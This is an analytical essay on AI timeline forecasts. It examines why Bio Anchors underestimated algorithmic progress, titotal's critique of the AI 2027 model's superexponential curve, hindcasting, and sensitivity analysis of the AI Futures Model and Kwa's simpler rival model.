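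In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, she warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Her figure for algorithmic progress came mostly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The 2019 system needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which meant the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

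Cotra assumed slower progress than that. She reasoned that researchers had worked directly on image-recognition benchmarks, but nobody could work directly on reducing the computation needed to train a transformative AI that didn't exist yet. She added that many readers would want to change this assumption. The same study had found faster progress in some newer kinds of AI, which was a reason to adjust the rate up instead of down.

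### What the report card found

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Bio Anchors at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Cotra also worked. He estimated that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. In his model, AI that can do some of the tasks helps improve the next AI and attracts more investment. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's summary, notes that counting this work makes timelines shorter. According to Alexander, it moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

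In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with measurements by Epoch AI, and in February 2026 Astral Codex Ten applied the comparison to Bio Anchors as well. Cotra's and Davidson's estimates of spending and the price of computation had been close to the measured values. This is impressive, since in 2020 few people expected companies to build data centres on close to the present scale. Neither forecast had allowed for longer training runs, which added somewhat to the growth in computing power.

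The large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra and Davidson assumed would improve by about 30% a year. Epoch AI measured about 200%, meaning the same hardware achieved three times as much each year. Overall, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7.

Cotra's central requirement is about 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Growth of 3.6 times a year covers 0.556 orders of magnitude annually (log₁₀ 3.6), so closing the gap takes 21.6 years. At 10.7 times a year, it takes 11.7 years. The two errors can also be separated. If total growth in the forecasts was 3.6 times a year and algorithms contributed a factor of 1.3, physical computing power must have been growing about 2.8 times a year. Epoch AI's figure for physical computing power was 3.6, which happens to equal the forecasts' total.

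| Inputs corrected | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cross 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 times | 21.6 |
| Physical computing power only | 4.7 times | 17.9 |
| Algorithms only | 8.3 times | 13.1 |
| Both | 10.7 times | 11.7 |

Correcting the assumption about algorithmic progress alone removes most of the delay. Cotra's decision to assume slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured explains only part of the error. Their rate of about 1.7 times a year would have reduced the 21.6 years to about 18. The rest of the error came from applying their study to the most advanced AI. The study measured progress in matching AlexNet, which was an easy task by 2019, and later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones.

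Counting 21.6 years from 2020 gives about 2042, a decade before Cotra's median. Her growth rate fell over time because she expected spending to rise steeply until 2025, then more slowly, and finally only as fast as the economy. This expected slowdown accounts for much of the extra decade.

### How much did the biological comparisons matter?

Each tenfold increase in the compute requirement delays the forecast date by 1.8 years at the growth rate Cotra and Davidson assumed, and by about one year at the rate Epoch AI measured. Lowering the brain estimate tenfold would therefore bring the date forward by only one or two years. Even the whole range from short to long horizons, which multiplies the requirement by ten million, shifts the date by about 13 years at the assumed rate and 7 at the measured rate.

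The evolution estimate was far too high and the lifetime estimate was too low, so they partly cancelled out. Astral Codex Ten reports that the forecast barely changes if only the most plausible comparison is kept, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

A more direct test is to keep Cotra's requirement and change the other inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* did this with predictions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest whose participants included superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier contests. Their median inputs moved Cotra's date from 2050 to about 2090, so the same requirement can give dates forty years apart. The Bio Anchors date depended mainly on growth in effective compute, and algorithmic progress was the part of that growth Cotra got most wrong.

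A large enough error in the training requirement can still change the forecast a great deal. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox reruns it with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox changed both the growth rates and the training requirement. The new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from Crox's starting point of 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the requirement alone, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, moved it to 2032. Crox lowered the requirement because AI systems of late 2024 could apparently already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. With both changes, the model gave late 2028, and Crox's average over faster and slower scenarios was 2030.

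Davidson's forecast was late for two reasons of roughly equal importance, the second being that its requirement was nearly four orders of magnitude higher than Crox's estimate. Bio Anchors needs less correction because its central requirement was lower than Davidson's. Applying measured growth from 2020, with no other correction, puts its forecast at about 2032.

The requirement also matters more when growth is slow. Late in Cotra's forecast, when spending could rise only with GDP, gaining one order of magnitude would have taken about four years. Growth has been faster in reality, so the requirement her critics disputed has mattered less than it did in her forecast.

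### Was the framework sound?

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that Cotra got the hard parts right, including her estimates of the compute required and her reliance on effective compute, but that one badly wrong number made her forecast too late.

Daniel Kokotajlo's experience supports this. He says Cotra's report changed his forecast from around 2050 to around 2030, because he accepted her model but disagreed with some of her inputs and replaced them with his own. But a model that gives 2030, 2050 or 2090 depending on who chooses the inputs is weak evidence about the date by itself. A critic asked Kokotajlo why he didn't admit that his intuition came first and the inputs afterwards. He replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

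The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method in 2021 because he didn't trust the comparisons and expected someone to discover a new way of building AI that no estimate of "algorithmic progress" could capture. He also argued that even if existing methods didn't work quickly, AI would arrive before 2050 because researchers would have decades to find better ones. Alexander accepts that this reasoning pointed in the right direction but thinks the existing methods turned out to be enough.

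In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, answered that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions the report didn't make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the weaknesses people had pointed out but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date. On that reading, AI arriving in 2030 would count little against Bio Anchors, since the report would still have shown that AI was likely this century even without a breakthrough. It would count much more against Cotra's published probabilities, which gave only about 10% to a date that early.

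The blogger Nostalgebraist complained instead that the whole model was an elaborate way of assuming Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips. Alexander thinks this was the wrong assumption to single out, since AGI now seems likely to arrive before the trend ends. But Nostalgebraist also remarked, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image recognition. Alexander credits him with seeing that a complicated model can depend on one or two poorly supported numbers, which a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified.

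A critic who published a reply to Alexander's half-defence thinks Alexander is too generous. Multiplying rough guesses works well when each guess is wrong by a factor of about two, because some errors are too high and others too low. With five such guesses, the typical error in the answer is only a factor of four or five. It doesn't work when one guess has no connection to reality, and the critic thinks the evolution estimate is an example. More than 90% of the computation in it comes from tiny worms called nematodes. This estimate happened to cancel out against another, but that is no reason to trust the process that produced both.

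The Bio Anchors forecast was too late because of an error in an ordinary trend that researchers could measure, so removing the strange comparisons would not have fixed it. The critic is still right that errors cancelling out is weak evidence for a method.

The same critic argues that Yudkowsky's new method did arrive as test-time compute, the computation an AI does while working on an answer. The critic estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander calls this a kink in the trend, too small to count as a new paradigm. Either way, Cotra's model doesn't include test-time compute. If AGI arrives around 2030 largely because of it, the corrected version of Bio Anchors will have given the right date partly by luck.

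David Schneider-Joseph found a more basic problem, which Alexander passed on to his readers in *Open Thread 422*. To judge how far AI lagged behind the brain, Cotra compared other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had nothing to do with AI algorithms, so their results would have been much the same twenty years earlier or later. Yet if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they improve by more than nine orders of magnitude in twenty years. A comparison that doesn't reflect such a large change can't show how much computation AI needed in 2020. Cotra also compared AI systems with animals, judging that one from 2019 was about as sophisticated as a bee, and those comparisons did depend on the date. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed the problem.

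This objection goes further than the argument about nematodes because it applies to the central estimate. It suggests that Cotra's judgement in 2020, rather than the biology, may have made her requirement reasonable.

A commenter on Alexander's essay doubts that one wrong input explains the date. The commenter suggests that Cotra may have been under unconscious social pressure to reach a conclusion that sounded reasonable. If she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else and still arrived around 2050. The commenter points to her 2022 update, which moved her median to 2040 through about five changes, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. Her median moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and she attributed the update more to thinking and conversation than to events.

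Alexander replied that the evidence had made him less inclined to believe that Cotra adjusted her inputs to reach a particular date. She had only one suitable study of algorithmic progress to work from, and her other inputs were mostly accurate, so he saw little room for adjustment. The commenter answered that the 2022 changes showed there had been plenty. That seems right, but it isn't evidence that she used that room to reach a particular date. The commenter admits that the suspicion is very hard to disprove.

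All of these verdicts assume that AGI will arrive around 2030, which nobody can yet confirm. Epoch AI's measurements show that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was too low, but they don't show that her date was wrong. Some readers still defend a median between 2045 and 2050 for transformative AI, because her definition requires economic growth of 20% to 30% a year, a much higher bar than most definitions of AGI. Alexander concedes that the date is still open and that calling the forecast a failure is a judgement.

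He also notes that the corrected date of 2030 matches what people in the field now expect. But some of those people learned to think about the question from Cotra, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Kokotajlo says her framework heavily influenced both him and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote Situational Awareness.

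## Does the forecast date come from the data or from the chosen curve?

In the timeline model behind AI 2027, the choice of curve could move the date by years, and the data couldn't show which curve was right. The model extended a measured trend in AI's time horizon, so its authors had to decide whether the trend would hold steady or accelerate. In June 2025, a computational physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of that decision and the rest of the model. The authors corrected several errors, which moved the model's median date more than two years later, but they kept the curve.

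### How the model worked

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used two methods to estimate when an AI company would have a superhuman coder. They define this as the point when the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 AI agents for every human research engineer, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The simpler method, time-horizon extension, starts from METR's measurements of time horizons on software tasks. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every 3.5 months since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a current doubling time of 4.5 months.

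They then chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose about a month and a half. Lifland chose ten years, mainly because METR's tasks leave out difficulties of real work such as poor feedback. The model calculated when AI would reach that horizon, then added about four months for making it fast and cheap enough and subtracted about one month because companies may have better AI internally than they have released.

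The other method, benchmarks and gaps, starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. It then adds time for everything that separates those tasks from an engineer's job. Lifland allowed 18 months for longer tasks, 6 for working without ready-made feedback, about 7 for speed and cost, and nearly 12 for the rest, all at the 2024 rate of progress. He trusted this method more. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch put their own numbers into it and got a median of 2032, four years later than his.

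Both methods needed an assumption about future doubling times. Growth could be exponential, with every doubling taking equally long; superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before; or it could slow down. Lifland gave these cases probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, while Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%.

The two main reasons given for expecting acceleration were that doublings in task length had recently become faster and that later doublings might require fewer new skills. A person who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one, while going from one day to two may be a bigger step.

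Zvi explains in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that AI's help with AI research was a second source of acceleration in the model, so even the runs labelled "exponential" accelerated over calendar time.

### What the curve does to the date

A simplified example, without AI's help or the adjustments for cost and release dates, shows how much the curve matters. Suppose the horizon starts at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and the target is 167 hours, about a month of work. The target is 668 times the starting horizon, which takes about 9.4 doublings (log₂ 668). If every doubling takes equally long:

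Time = 4.5 × 9.4 ≈ 42 months

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the times form a geometric series:

Time = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^9.4) / 0.1 ≈ 28 months

As the number of doublings grows, 0.9 raised to that number approaches zero, so the total approaches 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore occur in the 17 months after the curve reaches the target, which makes the horizon infinite by month 45.

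Now suppose AI starts with a horizon 1,000 times shorter, about one second, and the first doubling still takes 4.5 months.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| 0.9 seconds | 87 months | 39 months |

The much worse start delays the target by 45 months with steady doubling, but by 11 months with the accelerating curve. The accelerating curve reaches the target by month 45 no matter how low the starting point is. The choice of curve can therefore affect the forecast date more than the starting data does.

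The accelerating curve also makes the forecast date depend less on the chosen target. Lifland's target of ten years is about 80 times Jurkovic's target of a month and a half. With steady doubling, AI would reach Jurkovic's target in 45 months and Lifland's in 73, a gap of 28 months. With the accelerating curve, it would reach them in 29 and 37 months, a gap of eight months.

The forecast date also depends on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Reaching 167 hours takes 34 months with a 5% reduction and about 23 months with a 15% reduction.

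### What titotal objected to

Titotal mainly objected that the forecast gave little reason for choosing this particular curve. Many curves grow faster than an exponential, and most don't reach infinity on a fixed date. The forecast also used a single value for the 10%, with no uncertainty and no explanation. A Reddit user had already tried starting the model at 15 nanoseconds. With that start, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, and the median was 2035.

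The supporting arguments didn't persuade titotal either. Recent fast doublings could be a temporary burst or a permanent shift to a faster but steady rate. The claim that longer tasks get easier might hold for people but not for language models, because they learn from examples and there are many more tutorials for an hour's work than for a year's.

A third argument, in a footnote, was that companies used to wait longer before releasing a model, with a rumoured seven months for GPT-4 against about one month for newer systems. But if the older systems were finished well before their release dates, the improvement since then took longer than the dates suggest. Correcting for this makes recent growth look slower, which is the opposite of what the argument was meant to show.

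Titotal also ran the model backwards. The superexponential curve with typical inputs missed METR's earlier measurements, and the "exponential" curve came closer but still did not fit well. The model implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

Other objections concerned differences between the code and the text. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, as first published, fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores and predicted that AI would match the best humans in 2026. Instead of that result, the simulation used date ranges that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Titotal called this a misrepresentation, which goes too far, because the paper listed those ranges below the fitted curve. But it didn't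 make clear that they replaced the curve, and a reader could easily have thought the date came from the benchmark data.

A graph on the AI 2027 website showed a curve rising through METR's measurements towards a superhuman coder in March 2027, but no version of the model had produced that curve. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%. Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo later plotted new AI systems on versions of this graph and treated the match as weak evidence for the forecast.

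Titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. Their forecasts for the arrival of the superhuman coder range from less than a year away to never. Titotal endorsed none of them and argued that eleven data points could not support a model with nine or more adjustable inputs.

### What the authors conceded and what they kept

The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and published a full reply in late 2025. They withdrew the argument about release dates and agreed that the RE-Bench step had little point and that their case for superexponential growth had been underdeveloped. They also added a disclaimer that the forecast relied heavily on intuition.

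They also apologised for the graph, and had since found a bug that made its curve too steep in 2025. The model's typical path to March 2027 was lower that year, so they argued that new AI systems would have looked even better against the real model. That may be true, but the comparisons people saw used a different curve from the model's.

Titotal's backward run had exposed a more serious bug. The model estimated the AI research speedup at each point between early 2025, when it was about 1.1, and the arrival of the superhuman coder, when Lifland expected it to be 8.5. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of these two numbers, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the geometric mean only to the part above 1, since a speedup of 1 means that AI gives no help. The halfway value should have been 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The bug also produced speedups below 1 in the past,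 which would mean that AI had slowed researchers down. Fixing it moved the median forecast nine months later.

Other corrections came from a second critic, Peter Johnson, and from the authors themselves. The largest was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to the simpler method's forecast. Making the 10% figure uncertain, as titotal wanted, added only one month, because values above and below 10% partly cancel in the median even though each gives a very different date.

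With Lifland's inputs, the corrections together moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The forecasters defended superexponential growth and decided that they should have given it a probability above 45%. METR measures time horizons against people, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible and arrives on a definite date, growth has to accelerate before then. They also argued that long projects depend on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which should improve together.

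This is a good argument that growth will accelerate eventually, but it doesn't show when the acceleration starts. Lifland guessed that it would become substantial for tasks that take weeks to months. If so, it would hardly help AI reach a target of one month. In the simplified example, steady doubling up to 167 hours followed by the accelerating curve would reach Lifland's ten-year target after about 65 months, much closer to the 73 months it would take with steady doubling throughout than to the 37 with immediate acceleration.

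They had a better answer to the experiments with tiny starting horizons. If doublings get easier as AI improves, a much weaker AI should also have a slower first doubling. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore shift the whole curve later instead of keeping the first doubling at 4.5 months. In the example, an AI with a one-second horizon would then need about 13 months for its first doubling and 112 months to reach the target, which is longer than with steady doubling. The strange result came from changing the starting horizon without changing the first doubling time. This answer doesn't settle which curve to use at the real starting point, where the example still gives 28 or 42 months depending on the curve.

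### Did the core conclusion survive?

Lifland and Kokotajlo said their core conclusion was that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. A 30% chance is enough to support that conclusion. Lifland added that, in his updated model, the chance would stay above 10% even without the built-in superexponential growth. The more precise claim that the simpler method gave a median of 2027 no longer holds.

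The story's date didn't depend on the model, since the team had nearly finished writing when METR published its trend. The modelling did help move Kokotajlo's median to 2028. But because the modellers set so many inputs by judgement, the model is a weak check on their judgement. Lifland said he had tried not to adjust the inputs to support his existing beliefs, but had probably done so to some extent.

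Outside commentators mostly accepted the technical criticism but disagreed about its implications. Zvi agreed that the model had too little uncertainty and broke down at much lower starting horizons. But he thought titotal was judging it by the standards of physics, when people have to make decisions about AI with or without a model that good. He didn't mind that the model produced an infinite horizon, since a model of runaway progress can be expected to give nonsense past that point. *The practical value of flawed models* praised the critique's detail but found titotal much too confident in concluding that people shouldn't base plans on such forecasts.

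Those responses support using an imperfect model, but they don't add evidence for its curve. METR (2026) accepts the argument for eventual superexponential growth, yet warns that the AI Futures Project's forecasts are highly sensitive to how superexponential that growth is, and that there is little data on this. The model that replaced this one has the same problem. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that removing the newer model's acceleration moves its forecast for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

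A commenter on titotal's critique noticed that when the curves are mixed, a forecaster who becomes less sure about the trend could appear to predict faster progress. If 45% of runs are superexponential and nearly all of them finish before the exponential ones, the overall median falls among the fastest exponential runs. Making the exponential inputs more uncertain produces more very fast runs as well as more very slow ones, so it can make the median earlier.

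### Testing a curve on the past

Titotal's backward run was a hindcast (Titotal and the authors call it a backcast), which tests whether a model reproduces what has already happened. Hindcasts are good at exposing mistakes, and the authors say they would have found the speedup bug had they run one before publication.

Hindcasting is less useful for choosing between curves. With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fits METR's past data much better, while the exponential curve fits the three earliest points worse. The forecasters admit that this was partly luck. They give little weight to the earliest points because METR used a different set of very short tasks for old systems, and because they find it odd to credit GPT-3 with a two-second horizon. So whether a curve passes can depend on which points the tester trusts.

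Forecasters usually choose a curve after seeing the data, and a flexible curve can fit random bumps in that data and then predict badly. A stricter test is to fit the curve to the earlier data and check how well it predicts the later data.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test to eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It used four measures of AI ability: Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks; METR's time horizon at 50% success; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and WeirdML, a test in which AI writes machine-learning code. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on that measure means the time horizon doubles at a constant rate.

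For each measure, Epoch AI fitted every curve to the earliest few results and compared its predictions with the later ones. It then added one more result, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the data. The main score was the average size of the errors over the six months after each cut-off. To check whether the best score was due to chance, Epoch AI also removed small parts of the data and checked whether a different curve then scored best.

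In data since 2023, three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. Two straight lines fit all three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress jumped once when reasoning models arrived and was then two to three times as fast. A single straight line fit the fourth measure, WeirdML, best. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

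This result gives some support to each side. Progress did accelerate, as Lifland and Jurkovic thought likely. But the curve that best fit time horizons was one of titotal's six, with a single switch to faster steady doubling, rather than one on which each doubling is quicker than the last. Several accelerating curves fit almost as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine the growth rate precisely. It also warned that the three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training.

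### Why the past can't settle it

A reanalysis of METR's results shows how little a good fit says about later years. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the same data with a statistical method from educational testing, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI together. All four fitted about equally well. The table gives the average date at which each reaches two horizons at 50% success:

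| Curve for AI ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (steady doubling) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve that levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

The forecast dates from the first three curves differ by less than a year for a one-month horizon and by two and a half years for a 125-year horizon. A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would favour the straight line and a gently accelerating power law. The analyst added the older results and found that the four curves still fitted about equally well.

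The analyst also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, like the one in AI 2027's model. The data barely changed the estimate of that date from the analyst's initial assumption. METR's results contained almost no information about whether or when this would happen.

Curves with very different futures can be nearly identical at first. In the simplified example, the horizon after one year is 95 minutes with steady doubling and 115 minutes if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Noise in the measurements could easily hide that difference. It becomes obvious only near the forecast date. By the time the accelerating curve reaches 167 hours, the steady one is at about 19 hours.

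More data would narrow the choice of curve only if progress keeps the same causes. A forecaster at the start of 2024 could have tested every smooth curve perfectly and still missed the change that reasoning models brought, because none had been released. Later evidence can also concern a different source of acceleration. The AI Futures Project inferred a research speedup of 1.7 for November 2026, but that figure describes how much AI helps researchers. It doesn't show whether going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks is a smaller step than going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks.

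## What can a sensitivity analysis show?

A sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. It can show how much a forecast date depends on assumptions that past data can't settle, such as how quickly time horizons accelerate. It is a numerical version of RAND's test for load-bearing assumptions, but it covers only the assumptions that the model includes as inputs.

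### Varying one input, then all of them

The simplest method is to change one input while keeping the others fixed. Suppose AI has to cross a certain distance in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, and crosses a fixed amount each year:

Years = distance / yearly growth

The distance is 8 or 12 orders of magnitude, growth is 0.5 or 1 a year, and all four combinations are equally likely.

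| Distance | Growth of 0.5 a year | Growth of 1 a year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| 12 | 24 years | 12 years | 18 years |
| Average | 20 years | 10 years | 15 years |

The shortest case is 8 years. From there, the longer distance alone adds 4 years and slower growth alone adds 8, but together they add 16, more than the sum of their separate effects. The longer distance adds 8 years instead of 4 when growth is slow, so its measured effect depends on which case the analyst starts from.

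Changing one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as inputs are added. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) shows why with a geometric argument. If a model has two inputs, each with a range, the possible combinations form a square. Changing one input at a time from the centre stays within the largest circle that fits inside the square, and that circle covers 79% of the square's area. With three inputs, the equivalent sphere fills 52% of a cube, and with ten inputs the share is about 0.25%. For the 33 inputs of the AI Futures Model, it is less than one part in a quadrillion. The corners outside the sphere are the cases in which several inputs are extreme at once.

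The alternative is to vary all the inputs together, usually by drawing them at random thousands of times. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* did this with 10,000 draws for Tom Davidson's model, the successor to Bio Anchors. An analyst can then divide the spread of the results among the inputs. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In the example, the mean is 15 years and the variance is (1 + 49 + 81 + 9) / 4, or 35.

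An input's first-order Sobol index is the variance of the output's averages at each value of that input, divided by the output's total variance. The average is 20 years with slow growth and 10 with fast growth, a variance of 25. The averages for the two distances are 12 and 18 years, a variance of 9.

Index for growth = 25 / 35 ≈ 71%

Index for distance = 9 / 35 ≈ 26%

The remaining 1, or about 3%, comes from the interaction between growth and distance, because distance matters more when growth is slow. The index also shows how much measuring each input would help. Learning the true growth rate would remove 71% of the variance on average, while learning the true distance would remove 26%. An input with a low index can still matter. If it brings the date forward in some conditions and delays it equally in others, its first-order index is zero. Analysts therefore often also calculate a total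 index, which includes interactions.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The model in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages, all driven by effective compute.

The first stage is the automation of coding. Forecasters choose the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the model extends METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute that horizon requires. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the required horizon was 125 years of human work and Kokotajlo's was 3 years. As effective compute approaches the required level, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. Researchers can then run experiments faster, but with diminishing returns, because experiments also need chips.

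In the second stage AI acquires research taste, until it matches the best human and becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. The model gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and the top researcher in a thousand a taste of 3.7, meaning 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. Research effort is taste multiplied by the rate of experiments. Software efficiency, S, then grows at a rate proportional to:

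Research effort / S^β

A higher β means that improvements get harder to find more quickly.

The third stage runs from there to superintelligence. Its speed depends largely on whether research taste improves faster than discoveries get harder. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If nothing else improves, each doubling of the AI research speedup takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. Lifland's central values of 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m give a factor of 1.21, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. Raising m by a little over a quarter would bring the factor below 1, and the doublings would get faster. The doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations with his inputs.

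### Which inputs move the dates

In the sensitivity analysis the group published with the model, the predicted date of an Automated Coder depends most on how superexponential the growth in time horizons is, and also strongly on the current doubling time and the required horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing how superexponential the growth is can alone move the date from 2028 to 2049.

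That range apparently uses Lifland's values for the other inputs. With Kokotajlo's, switching from superexponential growth to steady doubling delays an Automated Coder by about five years, to 2034. One reason for the difference is the required horizon. Raising it from 3 years to 125 adds 5.4 doublings, which take a long time at a steady rate but very little if each is faster than the last. Kokotajlo also found that steady doubling would still give 2030 if he used the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024. The effect of the most influential input therefore depends on the values of the others, as Saltelli and Annoni would have expected.

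The time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly research taste improves with effective compute. Kwa noticed that it also seemed to depend on the time-horizon input. It was 2.7 years when each doubling of the time horizon was 10% easier than the last, and over 4 years when doublings didn't get easier. This was odd because time horizons are supposed to matter only in the first stage.

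Brendan Halstead, one of the group's modellers, tested an explanation for why the time-horizon inputs slowed takeoff. He first made each doubling only 1% easier than the last, which gave an Automated Coder in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. He then undid that change and lengthened the current doubling time to 9.5 months, which moved the dates to December 2039 and February 2044. Takeoff lasted four years and two months in both runs. The inputs were slowing it mainly by delaying its start until a period when computing power grows more slowly in the model. A sensitivity analysis can show that an input matters without showing why, and Halstead needed a second experiment to find the reason.

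### Why the new model gave later dates

The first version of the AI Futures Model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027. With every input at its median, the old model's time-horizon method gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 with superexponential growth, or September 2028 without it. The new model gave December 2031. The group divided the five-year difference roughly as follows:

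| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

About three of the five years came from changes to the model's structure. The old model included only labour as an input to research, and its authors had unknowingly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find. In that model, if AI doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely. The old model also overstated how much AI would help before there was a superhuman coder, partly because of the bug that titotal's criticism exposed.

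Varying the old model's inputs couldn't have revealed most of this, because the model had no input for experiment compute and no way to make discoveries harder over time. These were unstated assumptions, the kind RAND had found to matter most in the Army's plans. Progress on METR's tasks was also slower than the group had expected, but that accounted for only about 0.6 of the five years.

The forecasters then adjusted the new model's dates for what they thought it still left out. Lifland's inputs gave late 2030 for an Automated Coder, but he set his own median at mid 2032 because the model might contain mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. Kokotajlo moved his date from 2029 to 2030. For takeoff, Lifland adjusted toward faster progress, raising the model's 43% chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder to 60%, mainly because AI might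 also automate chip design and production.

### A deliberately simpler model

Kwa tested the structure more directly by building a rival model with 8 inputs instead of 33. He removed time horizons, superexponential growth and research taste. He also assumed that AI never fully automates AI research and that the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research. If AI does a share f of the work, humans can concentrate on the rest, so each remaining task gets 1 / (1 − f) times as much human labour. That is twice as much at 50% automation and a hundred times as much at 99%. The speedup in research is much smaller because extra labour has diminishing returns.

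Most of these changes should delay the forecast, yet METR reports a median of 2032 for 99% automation of AI research. This is fairly good evidence that a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on superexponential time horizons. It is weaker evidence about takeoff, which the simpler model doesn't forecast.

Kwa's sensitivity analysis sets one input at a time to a chosen value, draws the others at random, and plots the median date. This is close to the calculation behind a first-order Sobol index, but with medians instead of averages. The two inputs that matter most are β, the rate at which software improvements get harder to find, and how much better AI has to become to go from automating half of AI research to automating 73% of it. For the second input, Kwa allowed an efficiency gain of between roughly 4.5 and 67 times.

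The median doesn't reach 2036 unless the required gain is above 37 times, and even a β of 0.9 gives only 2034. Kwa concluded that dates after 2036 would require both inputs to be high. Changing only one input from a central case would miss that combination. The relative importance of labour and computing power hardly affects the date, because both grow quickly in the model.

Kwa went further and argued that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought the simpler model's forecast was implausibly confident even about 2040, and Kwa agreed that he was less certain than its output implied. Both models also use an S-shaped automation curve and the same equation for software progress, and Kwa based his projection of computing power after 2030 on the AI Futures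 Project's.

### The revisions of April and August 2026

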